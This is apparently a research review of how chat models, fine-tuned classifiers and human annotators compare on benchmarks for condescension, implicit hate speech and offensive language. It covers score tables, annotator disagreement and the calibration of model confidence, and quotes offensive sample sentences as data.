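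A broader test would use the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, described in *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021). It contains 44,355 short comments on opinion articles in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, each labeled by at least three annotators, and its labels include "condescending". The paper's example of that label, "So, everyone who disagrees with her and YOU are fascists?", is more sneering than pitying, so a model could do well on this corpus and still fail on charity appeals. The paper *ChatGPT* (2023) gave the chatbot comments from this corpus and asked it to choose from eight attributes, including "condescending" and "sarcastic". The chatbot labeled "Fuddle duddle is back!" as "sarcastic", but the annotators had labeled it "healthy". No scores for newer chat models on the "condescending" label were found either. EDOS, a dataset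 of sexist posts with a category for condescension, would provide another test.

Chat models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and a current one would probably detect the stereotype about single-parent families. But the prompt would still have to include the annotators' guidelines and many of their decisions, because even a more capable model couldn't otherwise predict that two "borderline" votes make a paragraph condescending while one doesn't, or that these annotators object to a call for blood donors. Several hundred labelled paragraphs would easily fit in a current model's prompt. Comparing the model's scores with and without them would help show whether its errors come from lacking the annotators' rules or from failing to detect condescension.

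## Benchmarks of implicit hate speech

Chat models have done considerably better on implicit hate speech than on condescension. GPT-4 (2023) beat the best earlier classifiers on three small English datasets, and GPT-4.1 (2025) came within a point or two of models trained on all of *Latent Hatred*, the best-known dataset in the field. Models trained on a dataset still lead when its labels are fine-grained. But many of them do far worse on other datasets, so part of their lead probably comes from learning the habits of one group of annotators.

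### Where the texts come from

The tweets in *Latent Hatred* were posted from 2015 to 2017 by accounts of American extremist groups, including white nationalists, neo-Nazis, anti-immigrant campaigners and black separatists. Researchers who want a yes-or-no task often drop the tweets labelled as explicit hate. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) did so in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, which left 5,460 implicitly hateful tweets and 13,206 non-hateful ones. Both kinds come from the same accounts, so the topic alone is weak evidence of hate. For example, one non-hateful tweet contains the words "white supremacy = pure evil".

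The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), released in 2020 with the paper *Social Bias Frames*, has about 45,000 social media posts, many from Reddit and Twitter. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each post was offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, which group it targeted and what it implied about that group. Cheremetiev and colleagues follow earlier work in counting a post as hateful if its combined offensiveness score is at least 0.5, so 54% of the corpus counts as hateful. This rule treats open and implied offence alike, so a model can do well on SBIC without being good at detecting subtle toxicity.

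ToxiGen (2022) contains toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. People rated a subset of the statements. Cheremetiev and colleagues used 9,900 of the rated statements and counted 3,774 as hateful. Since one model wrote all the statements, the prejudice in them may be more uniform in style than the prejudice people express online.

### GPT-4 in 2023

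*Transfer Learning and Lexicon-Based Approaches for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, by Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Bölöni, reports one of the first tests of GPT-4 on implicit hate. In September 2023 they had GPT-4 sort the 8,282 texts of a dataset called THOS into explicit hate, implicit hate and normal speech, using a prompt that gave no definitions. GPT-4 labeled 2,582 texts as implicit hate and human annotators labeled 1,878, but only 855 texts received that label from both. GPT-4's precision on implicit hate was therefore 33% and its recall 46%. Its macro-F1 over the three classes was 57.8. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 4,900 of the texts and tested on about 1,600 others, had a macro-F1 of 71.9.

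This looks much like GPT-4's failure on condescension, but Almohaimeed and colleagues also checked some of the labels. They gave two experts 200 texts on which GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed. The experts sided with GPT-4 on about 40% and with the annotators on about 60%. The two experts agreed with each other on 169 of the 200 texts, with a kappa of 0.64.

As a rough calculation, suppose that GPT-4 was right in 40% of the 2,750 cases where it disagreed with the annotators, in both directions, and that every label they agreed on was correct. Its macro-F1 would then rise from 57.8 to about 76, while the original human labels, scored against the same corrected labels, would get only about 82. RoBERTa's score would also change by an unknown amount, so the calculation doesn't show that GPT-4 is better. But it suggests that much of GPT-4's apparent failure came from errors in the human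 labels.

Other errors came from GPT-4 itself or from the missing definitions. It often failed to flag attacks on individuals, which the THOS annotators counted as hate. It also flagged harmless remarks that mentioned a vulnerable group, such as an Asian person's complaint about being forced to eat rice every day. Cheremetiev and colleagues note that earlier work found the same excessive focus on sensitive groups in other prompted models, along with poorly calibrated confidence.

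### Insults without insulting words

GPT-4 did much better in the tests by Jaremko and colleagues, who used three datasets of single sentences:

- The first has 2,221 sentences from Twitter about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women, such as "Muslims dislike peace."
- The second has 1,797 sentences by crowdworkers and covers euphemistic insults, such as "You are truly the best at doing nothing."
- The third has 1,000 comparisons, also by crowdworkers, such as "You behave like a toddler on acid."

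The harmless sentences in each dataset closely resemble the abusive ones in structure and meaning, which leaves few accidental clues for a classifier to learn. The scores below are macro-F1, and the prompts asked whether each sentence was "offensive".

| | Identity groups | Euphemisms | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 64.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA-3, zero-shot | 79.4 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
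| GPT-4, zero-shot | 81.3 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 82.4 | 78.0 | 74.9 |
| Best earlier classifier | 77.7 | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| One human annotator | 81.8 | 78.3 | 77.6 |

With no examples, GPT-4 beat the best earlier classifier on all three datasets, though its 0.6-point margin on euphemisms is too small to mean much. The earlier classifiers had the advantage of using features that people had marked in the sentences, such as whether a sentence generalises about a group. A version that detected these features automatically with word lists scored only 71.9 on identity groups.

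The earlier classifiers were weaker than they could have been, however. Two were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features, and the third was built on BERT, a 2018 model. None had more than about 2,200 sentences to train on, whereas RoBERTa had thousands of paragraphs in the condescension tests. The task also suits a chat model better than detecting condescension does. Most people would call "You are truly the best at doing nothing" an insult, so the word "offensive" in a prompt conveys roughly the standard that the annotators applied, but "condescending" conveys much less of the standard behind *Don't Patronize Me!*.

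The human scores also require careful interpretation. The correct answer was the majority vote of five annotators, and the human baseline was the judgment of one annotator picked at random. A majority vote cancels out some individual quirks, so a model can predict it better than a typical person does without understanding insults any better. GPT-4 scored about the same as one annotator on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the third.

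Jaremko and colleagues got their best results by splitting the question into smaller ones. For the sentences about identity groups, they used a rule from earlier research that counts a sentence as abusive if it describes a habit rather than a single event and also presents the group as wrongdoers or as people who defy social norms. "All women grapple with the voice of self-doubt in one way or another" describes a habit but presents women as neither, so it counts as harmless. The rule scored 86.2 when GPT-4 answered the three smaller questions, with ten examples for each, and 77.7 when people answered them. GPT-4 had scored 82.4 when asked directly, so its direct answers apparently didn't make full use of what it could detect in the sentences.

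Adding labelled training data to this approach helped little. A logistic regression trained on GPT-4's answers to all the questions scored 86.9 on identity groups, 79.5 on euphemisms and 75.6 on comparisons. The comparisons score was slightly lower than GPT-4's with a single question and no training.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on *Latent Hatred*

*Latent Hatred* is larger and messier than these three small datasets. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) tested newer chat models on it in two tasks. The first was to sort tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate, and the second was to sort implicitly hateful tweets into the dataset's six types, such as white grievance and irony. The prompts defined every label. The trained models were Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

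| | Three classes | Six types |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, all training data | 61 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1, all training data | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 54 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 60 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1, 16-shot | 63 | 38 |
| GPT-5-chat, zero-shot | 51 | 58 |
| GPT-5-chat, 16-shot | 60 | 40 |

On the three-class task, GPT-4.1 did about as well as models trained on thousands of labelled tweets. Its 16-shot score varied by about five points from run to run, so its lead of a point or two over the trained models isn't meaningful. In classifying the six types, the trained models scored six to ten points higher than the better chat models. One would expect training to help most here, because ElSherief and colleagues needed seven pilot rounds to teach three assistants to tell the types apart, and a short definition can't replace that.

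Without examples, GPT-5-chat did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on the three-class task, but examples closed most of the gap. A model loses points on this task if it recognises a hateful tweet but calls it explicit when the annotators called it implicit, and examples show where the annotators drew that line. On the six types, however, examples lowered both models' scores by almost 20 points, and GPT-4o-mini fell to 15, about the score expected from random guessing. Such a large drop seems more likely to come from how the models handled the long prompt than from a poorer understanding of hate.

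GPT-5-chat, from August 2025, is the newest chat model in these comparisons. Only a minority of hate speech research tests for implicit hate. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed detection studies from 2017 to 2025. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) reports that only 17 of them (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate and 20 fully reported on bias or fairness.

### Whether size, instruction tuning and a few examples help

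Large chat models differ from RoBERTa in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025) tried to separate the effects in *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, using models of up to about a billion parameters. The models had to mark the words that identify the target, such as "Immigrants" in "Immigrants are taking all the jobs". SBIC and *Latent Hatred* don't mark these words, so a GPT model supplied the reference answers, and the scores measure agreement with that model.

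Larger models did not consistently score higher. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, scored an F1 of 72.5 on *Latent Hatred* and 75.8 on SBIC, ahead of the billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 at 70.8 and 74.2. But RoBERTa had trained on the task, while Boudraa and colleagues describe LLaMA as prompted without examples. Within the SmolLM2 family of very small models, the larger version scored higher in one comparison and lower in another. These results provide little evidence about GPT-4, which is far larger than any of these models.

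Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, raised scores by 1.3 to 2.3 points in every pair compared. Training on a few labelled examples also seemed to work nearly as well as training on the full datasets. The smallest SmolLM2 scored 64.0 on *Latent Hatred* and 68.2 on SBIC after training on ten examples from each, compared with 66.0 and 69.8 after training on the full datasets.

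These last two findings are in doubt because the paper also gives 66.0 and 69.8 as the same model's scores with no training. If those are the untrained scores, ten examples made the model worse and the full datasets didn't improve it. If they are the trained scores, the instruction-tuning comparison may not be about prompting. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, and readers can't rely on the findings until someone repeats the tests.

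ModernBERT scored an F1 of 0.89 on OffensiveLang, a dataset of 8,270 sentences written by ChatGPT. A program that flagged every sentence would get the same score, because 80% of the sentences are offensive. ModernBERT's recall of 100% and precision of 78% are also close to what that program would get, so the score is weak evidence of the superior ability that Boudraa and colleagues infer from it.

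### Trained models on unfamiliar data

Platforms will use a detector on posts that differ from its training data, so its score on familiar data may be the wrong one to look at. Boudraa and colleagues pooled test texts from SBIC, *Latent Hatred* and OffensiveLang, and RoBERTa-large still came first with 72.4. A pooled test shows whether a model can handle mixed sources, but testing transfer requires training it on one dataset and testing it on another.

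Cheremetiev and colleagues did this with embedding models. Like RoBERTa, these turn a text into a vector, but the larger ones are adapted from the kind of language model that powers chatbots. The largest, NV-Embed, is adapted from Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on *Latent Hatred*, then tested it on SBIC, ToxiGen and DynaHate, whose writers tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier. The table also shows scores for LAHN, an earlier system built on RoBERTa, and for NV-Embed when trained directly on each dataset. All scores are macro-F1.

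| Test data | LAHN, trained on *Latent Hatred* | NV-Embed, trained on *Latent Hatred* | NV-Embed, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred* | 80.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| SBIC | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| DynaHate | 49.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen | 64.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

The two systems score almost the same on *Latent Hatred*, but they are 13 to 23 points apart on the other datasets. LAHN's 49.5 on DynaHate is about what random guessing would score. The first row gives the kind of score that most papers lead with, but it doesn't predict the results on the other datasets.

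Training on SBIC instead gave similar results. LAHN scored 85.8 on SBIC and 64.1 on *Latent Hatred*, while E5, the smallest of the embedding models, scored 86.7 and 58.7.

Cheremetiev and colleagues found that the NV-Embed classifier was confident and usually right about tweets that called for deporting immigrants. But it also tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people, and to miss hateful ones about the American alt-right. It had evidently learned which topics usually went with which label. Such associations raise the score on more tweets from the same accounts but are of little use on Reddit, which partly explains these drops.

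Part of NV-Embed's drop from 87.0 to 77.0 comes from a difference in labelling. Annotators for *Latent Hatred* looked for hate against a group, while those for SBIC looked for offence. A model that had learned the first standard perfectly would still get many SBIC posts "wrong", so the drop overstates how much of NV-Embed's skill was specific to one dataset.

Fine-tuning teaches a model more than the annotators' habits. When the researchers froze NV-Embed's weights and trained only a small classifier on top, it scored 79.8 on *Latent Hatred*, 1.4 points below the fully adapted version, and 76.6 on ToxiGen, 8 points below. Adapting the whole model to extremists' tweets therefore helped more on ToxiGen's GPT-3-written sentences than on other tweets from the same source. If the model had learned only the annotators' habits, adapting it should have helped more on the tweets.

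Larger models generally transferred better, but size alone did not ensure good transfer. Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3, all with seven or eight billion parameters, scored between 63 and 71 on ToxiGen after fine-tuning on *Latent Hatred*, far below NV-Embed's 84.8. Cheremetiev and colleagues got these scores by training a classifier on vectors extracted from the models, not by prompting them with a question, so the test does not reflect how people normally use chat models. The training settings also differed from those for NV-Embed. For these reasons, their conclusion that current instruction-following models have limits as hate speech detectors goes too far.

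Merging datasets doesn't remove the problem. Jaremko and colleagues also tried their prompts on ISHate, which combines seven existing datasets, including *Latent Hatred* and ToxiGen. Their chat models did much worse on it than trained classifiers had in earlier work. One explanation they give is that the seven sources differ in style and in how much abuse they contain. A trained classifier can learn to recognise the source and guess the label from that, which a prompted model can't do. ISHate also has some odd labels. It labels "Whiteteacher puts Negro in his place!" as harmless, so a model that called it abusive would be marked wrong.

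### Korean political comments

Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *From Ground Trust to Truth*, fine-tuned a detector on each of five Korean datasets of offensive language, whose comments date from 2018 to 2022. They then tested the detectors on 9.28 million comments that readers left on a website's political news stories in 2024. The study covers offensive language in general, including open abuse.

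On test sets from the five older datasets, the trained models outperformed the prompted ones, as usual. KcBERT, a Korean version of BERT, had an average F1 of 85, compared with 78 for Trillion, the best of three prompted models. On the new comments, the five detectors often gave conflicting labels. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.28, compared with 0.64 among five versions of a prompt, each given to three language models.

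The detectors that had scored highest on their own test sets did worst on the new comments. Those trained on the KODOLI and K-MHaS datasets had scored about 90, but they matched the consensus on only 43% and 46% of the new comments. The detector trained on KoLD had scored 84 and matched the consensus on 87%.

However, Yu and colleagues defined the consensus as the majority vote of three methods, two of which relied on prompted language models, so it favours the labels those models tend to give and can't be treated as the truth. The prompted methods flagged about 83% of the comments as offensive, while the combined trained detectors flagged 62%, and either figure could be closer to Korean readers' judgement. Answers to the different prompts were also more likely to agree because they all came from the same three models. The study does show that five detectors with good published scores can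 give very different answers about the same comments.

A prompted chat model has not been fine-tuned on one dataset's labels, so its accuracy should drop less on new data. It may still consistently apply a standard that is wrong for the site.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Two recent designs try to keep the advantages of training without thousands of labels. SMARTER, developed by Nghiem and colleagues, exploits a weakness of language models, which will generate an argument for almost any label if told to. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on up to 256 posts per class, each with its label and a written explanation. For every post, the model then wrote one explanation of the correct label and one of each wrong label, so a single labelled post yielded several training examples. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers,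 to train the model to favour the explanation of the correct label.

With 256 posts per class, about 7% of the training data, this version of Llama scored 69 on the three-class task. The same model scored 62 after ordinary training on all the data, and GPT-4.1's best score was 63. On the six-type task, SMARTER used 57% of the data and scored 60, below the 67 from full training and only slightly above GPT-5-chat's 58.

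The comparison with full training makes SMARTER look somewhat better than it should. Its models had already been trained on HateCOT, a large collection of toxic posts with labels and explanations, which the 7% doesn't include. On HateXplain, another hate speech dataset, the score was 52 without HateCOT, 58 with it and 64 after the preference training, so each step contributed about half of the gain. The small sample was also balanced between the classes, while explicit hate is rare in the full dataset. Balanced training usually raises macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

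In a second stage, one model trained on explanations that another had written. This raised the scores of the weaker model, T5, by one to four points. T5 then overtook the best Llama version by 66 to 64 on HateXplain and by 61 to 60 on the six types. But Llama fell short of its earlier best scores after training on T5's explanations.

The other design, FAID, combines a small model with a chat model. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, published it in August 2026. They argue that implicit hate calls for different kinds of information in different cases, so FAID first sorts each text into one of three groups:

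- Shallow texts have a meaning that is plain from the wording. A small BERT model labels them directly.
- Targeted texts allude to a particular group or event. The paper's example is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea," which it reads as a reference to enslaved people thrown overboard. GPT-4 writes an explanation, and a BERT model labels the text and explanation together.
- Context-dependent texts could be innocent or not, such as "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." GPT-4 labels these with the help of a written guide, which it had revised while working through ten labelled examples.

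FAID correctly classified 82.3% of SBIC posts and 69.6% of *Latent Hatred* tweets. GPT-4 on its own, with a few examples in the prompt, correctly classified 75.4% and 64.5%. The closest competitor, DuPL, which has language models debate the possible hateful elements of a text, reached 79.6% and 66.9%. DuPL had a higher F1 than FAID on *Latent Hatred* (74.0 compared with 71.5), but FAID makes fewer language model calls, about 0.7 per text compared with 2.5 for DuPL.

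FAID outperformed the trained encoders in this comparison, but they had at most 800 labelled examples each, so the result shows only what is possible with little data. In Cheremetiev and colleagues' tests, NV-Embed classified about 87% of SBIC posts correctly when trained on SBIC's full training set, and about 77% when trained only on *Latent Hatred*. The latter is close to GPT-4's 75.4% in this comparison. The test posts were not identical, but the figures suggest that a good trained detector and a 2023 chat model perform about equally well on data that is new to both.

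FAID's method for targeted texts trains on the test texts without their labels, so a moderator who has to judge posts one at a time as they arrive couldn't use it in that form.

The gains depend heavily on GPT-4. When Wang, Tao and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, accuracy on SBIC fell to 72.9%, below that of GPT-4 alone. With DeepSeek-V3, accuracy was 76.7%. They had chosen GPT-4 for the English datasets, and the prompts may suit it better than the other models.

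On *Latent Hatred*, the small model classified only 63.7% of the shallow tweets correctly, the worst result of the three groups, although these tweets were supposed to be easy. GPT-4 with its written guide classified 71.0% of them correctly. On the shallow texts in SBIC, GPT-4 raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%. It took seconds or longer for each text, while the small model took a few hundredths of a second. Using the small model for these texts saves time and money but leads to more mistakes.

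## Tests on examples that human annotators disagree about

The benchmarks above mostly score models against majority labels, even when annotators disagreed. Some datasets keep every vote, so researchers can score models separately on clear and contested texts. In one such test, GPT-4o (2024) agreed with the majority about as often as a single annotator did, even on tweets where the annotators split three to two. But it gave little sign that those tweets were contested.

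### A dataset that keeps the votes

*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) introduced MD-Agreement, a set of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Five American crowdworkers judged whether each tweet was offensive. A tweet's hard label is the majority judgment, and its soft label is the share of annotators who called it offensive. "Come on man! Lock'em up!!! #maga" has a soft label of 0.2 and "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" has 0.4, but both have the same hard label, harmless. Neither kind of label shows whether different groups of raters voted differently.

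*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition that included MD-Agreement, ranked systems mainly on how well they predicted soft labels, because its organisers thought nobody could assume a true answer existed. It also notes that MD-Agreement's creators looked for tweets likely to cause disagreement. All five annotators agreed on 42% of the tweets, four agreed on 29% and three on 28%. A model therefore probably scores lower overall on MD-Agreement than it would on an ordinary sample of tweets.

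A split vote doesn't always mean that the offence is subtle. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a manual review of 2,570 contested tweets from the dataset. About 41% touched on topics or opinions that readers judge by their own politics, and 23% contained swearing. Only 6% were sarcastic, and 13% lacked necessary context. The reviewers found just 12 plain labelling errors. Three of the five annotators called "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" offensive. The split was presumably over the swear word rather than anything the tweet implies.

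### Accuracy on split votes

Lu and colleagues tested twelve chat models, most of them from 2024. The prompt defined offensive language, gave no examples and asked for a yes or no. The table shows how often six of the models matched the majority, in percent. The last two rows are calculated from the vote counts.

| | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
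| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 80.7 | 59.9 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6 | 76.4 | 60.0 | 78.6 |
| o1-preview | 92.0 | 77.5 | 59.1 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 91.4 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.6 | 70.1 | 57.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0 | 62.4 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| One of the five annotators | 100 | 80 | 60 | 82.7 |
| Calling every tweet harmless | 80.9 | 64.7 | 54.6 | 68.7 |

Lu and colleagues take the fall from left to right as a sign that the models can't resolve subjective cases, but "failure" is too strong a word for GPT-4o's results. When five annotators split three to two, one picked at random agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and GPT-4o does so 59.9% of the time. It also matches a single annotator on the four-to-one tweets and does worse only on the unanimous ones, where its 6% error rate is hard to excuse.

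Even this comparison favours the annotator, because their own vote counts towards the majority. A fairer comparison checks each annotator against the majority of the other four, counting ties as half right. By that measure, a new annotator from the same pool would match the majority on about 74% of all the tweets, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

No model could score much above 60% on the tweets that split annotators three to two, because chance partly determines which side gets the majority. If 60% of all possible annotators would side with the majority, a second panel of five would reach the same verdict only 68% of the time.

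Disagreement among annotators explains less of the weaker models' errors. At every level of agreement, GPT-3.5 did worse than a program that calls every tweet harmless. On tweets where annotators split three to two, even GPT-4o beat that program by only five points.

Trained classifiers show the same decline. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites F1 scores from earlier work of about 0.91 on MD-Agreement's unanimous tweets and 0.62 on those that split annotators three to two, and finds the same trend in several other models.

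Newer chat models also seem to behave like an additional human annotator. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three doctoral students labelled the same texts from the same instructions. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and they disagreed mostly on texts the students also disagreed about. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the humans and between humans and models. The tasks concerned politics rather than toxicity, and the models may have had an advantage because the three students were also the researchers and GPT-5.5 helped to draft the instructions. Searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no MD-Agreement scores for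 GPT-5 or later models.

### Ambiguous condescension

The PclGPT study includes a similar but smaller test for condescension. Wang and colleagues scored five models on a dataset with no ambiguous texts, then with a few, then with all of them.

| | None | A few | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64.3 | 61.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 54.5 |
| ChatGLM | 48.1 | 48.8 | 48.3 |
| BERT | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
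| PclGPT | 67.7 | 71.5 | 72.8 |

GPT-4 (2023) lost 11.0 points in all. The paper reports a fall of 8.7 points, but that counts only the last step. Without the ambiguous texts, GPT-4 was 2.2 points behind PclGPT, a much smaller gap than in the study's main results. If the test is sound, most of GPT-4's disadvantage came from texts that are only marginally condescending.

Wang and colleagues don't name the dataset or the metric, and they don't say how many texts they added or who decided which were ambiguous. They describe the added texts only as having "more marginal condescending attributes". Without each annotator's votes, nobody can compare GPT-4's 54.5 with the score of a single annotator.

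The rise in PclGPT's score is also odd, because harder texts should lower a model's score, as they did for GPT-4, or at best leave it unchanged. PclGPT may have learned from similar texts in training how these annotators decide marginal cases. Or most of the added texts may have had the same label, which would affect the scores of models that flag often differently from those of models that flag rarely. The table supports the idea that prompted models' scores fall most on marginal cases, but it can't show why.

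### Which way the models err

On MD-Agreement, the models mislabeled harmless tweets as offensive more often than they mislabeled offensive tweets as harmless. Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 45.8% on tweets that three annotators called harmless and two called offensive. They warn that moderation systems with this bias would remove legitimate posts.

That figure hides large differences between models. From the published accuracy and F1 scores one can work out roughly how often each model flagged the three-to-two tweets:

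| | Majority said offensive | Majority said harmless |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five annotators | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 77% |

GPT-4o flagged contested tweets almost exactly as often as the annotators did. GPT-4 Turbo distinguished the two kinds of tweet nearly as well, with a gap of 19 points compared with GPT-4o's 20, but it flagged far more of both. Its problem was mostly a low threshold for flagging, which a stricter prompt might correct.

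The F1 scores give the opposite ranking. On the tweets that split annotators three to two, GPT-4o has the lowest F1 of the twelve models, 57.1, and GPT-4 Turbo has the highest, 64.6. A program that flagged all of these tweets would score 62.4. When nearly half the texts count as offensive, a model can get a high F1 on the offensive class by flagging too many of them.

The same problem affects a finding about sarcasm. Lu and colleagues report that four models averaged an F1 of 83.8 on contested tweets with swearing but only 54.6 on sarcastic ones, and conclude that models struggle with meaning that depends on context. But 71% of the tweets with swearing count as offensive, compared with 31% of the sarcastic ones. A model that flagged every tweet would score about 83 on swearing and 47 on sarcasm. The four models beat those scores by about one point for swearing and seven for sarcasm, so the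 results don't show that sarcasm was harder for them.

GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 both labeled "This is Amerikkka! #blacklivesmatter" offensive in all five of their answers, though three of the five annotators did not. Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to the hashtag. In most of its answers, LLaMA-3 also missed an insult that compared the mayor of Minneapolis to a "more Soy version of Justin Trudeau". Readers have to know that "soy" is slang for weak and unmanly to recognize the insult. GPT-4o apparently interpreted the slang correctly, since it labeled the tweet offensive in three of its five answers.

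Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, looked for excessive flagging in implicit hate speech. They tested LLaMA-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier, on *Latent Hatred*, SBIC and ToxiGen. They removed texts with profanity, kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones, and included six labelled examples in each prompt. They also varied the form of the question: yes or no, a choice between A and B, a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral", and two versions that also asked for an explanation or the target of the hate.

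LLaMA-2 and Mixtral flagged too many posts as hateful on *Latent Hatred* and SBIC. With options A and B, Mixtral had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% on SBIC, which means it called every post hateful. Zhang and colleagues found that the models reacted to sensitive groups and topics even when no one expressed hostility. Their example of a harmless text is the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home." The harmless sentences in ToxiGen are tamer, and the models mostly flagged about the right number of sentences there.

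The tendency also depends on how researchers ask. On SBIC, the A-or-B question made Mixtral flag everything, but asking for an explanation raised its precision to 79%, with 86% recall. The same A-or-B question made it miss 84% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. GPT-3.5 was fairly balanced in this study and, if anything, flagged too little, yet on MD-Agreement it flagged about 73% of the tweets that a three-to-two majority called harmless. Zhang and colleagues asked about hate speech and gave examples, whereas Lu and colleagues' definition of offensive language included any profanity or vulgar expression, so a model that applied it literally would have to flag "I love this shit!"

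At least one newer model errs in the same direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-mini (2025) to relabel texts written by language models. The model labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and 270 harmless that people had labelled hateful. Its precision was 81.7% and its recall was 91.8%.

### Confidence and disagreement

A model that can't do better than 60% on tweets that annotators split three to two on could still be useful if it warned moderators that people would disagree. Lu and colleagues measured this by asking whether each tweet was offensive at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a chat model chooses each word. They counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and treated the average as the model's confidence that the tweet was offensive. For example, four yeses and one no give a confidence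 of 0.8.

They then compared this number with the soft label. If $y_i$ is the soft label of tweet $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's average answer and $m$ is the number of tweets, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

so that 0 is a perfect match. On a three-to-two tweet the soft label is 0.4 or 0.6. A program that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.1 each time, for an error of 0.01. A program that was always certain would be off by 0.4 when it picked the majority's side and by 0.6 when it didn't. If it was right 60% of the time, its error would be

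$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

GPT-4o's error was 0.19, much closer to the error of the program that is always certain. The other models had errors between 0.20 and 0.25. They also rarely changed their answers between runs. The kappa between runs of the same model stayed above 0.75 even on tweets that split the annotators three to two.

Over the whole dataset, GPT-4o had the lowest squared error of the models tested, 0.114. A program that answered 0.34, the average soft label, for every tweet would do slightly better, with 0.109. Unlike that program's answers, GPT-4o's were correlated with the votes, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But GPT-4o expressed nearly all its judgements as certainties, which squared error penalises heavily.

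This is a clearer fault than the drop in accuracy, but "overconfident" may not be quite the right word for it, because nobody prompted the models to rate their confidence or predict how other people would vote. Someone who finds a tweet offensive will probably say so all five times they are asked, without believing that everyone else agrees. Repeated sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it is a poor way to find texts that people disagree about, which is what a moderator needs to do.

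Comparing several models works better for finding tweets that annotators disagree about. On tweets that annotators labelled unanimously, different models generally agreed with one another, with a kappa above 0.6. When annotators split three to two, many pairs of models had a kappa below 0.4, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a kappa of only 0.28. Each model still gave its answers with fairly high confidence. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review.

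### Asking for a percentage

Researchers can also ask a model for a probability, either that its own answer is correct or that an annotator would choose a given label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a text that 60% of annotators gave the same label. A model that picks this label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that text, because the majority label counts as correct, but its confidence is 40 percentage points too high as a prediction of the annotators' votes.

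Zhang and colleagues compared the confidence a model stated, the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer, and the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no". All three measures of confidence tended to stay in a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard. On SBIC, for instance, LLaMA-2's stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 80%. Its accuracy happened to be 77%, so it looked well calibrated. On ToxiGen, where it was right 92% of the time, its stated confidence was too low.

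The models may have stated a narrow range of confidence partly because they copied the pattern in the prompt's six examples. Those examples gave confidences of 60%, 70%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 90%, which average 73%.

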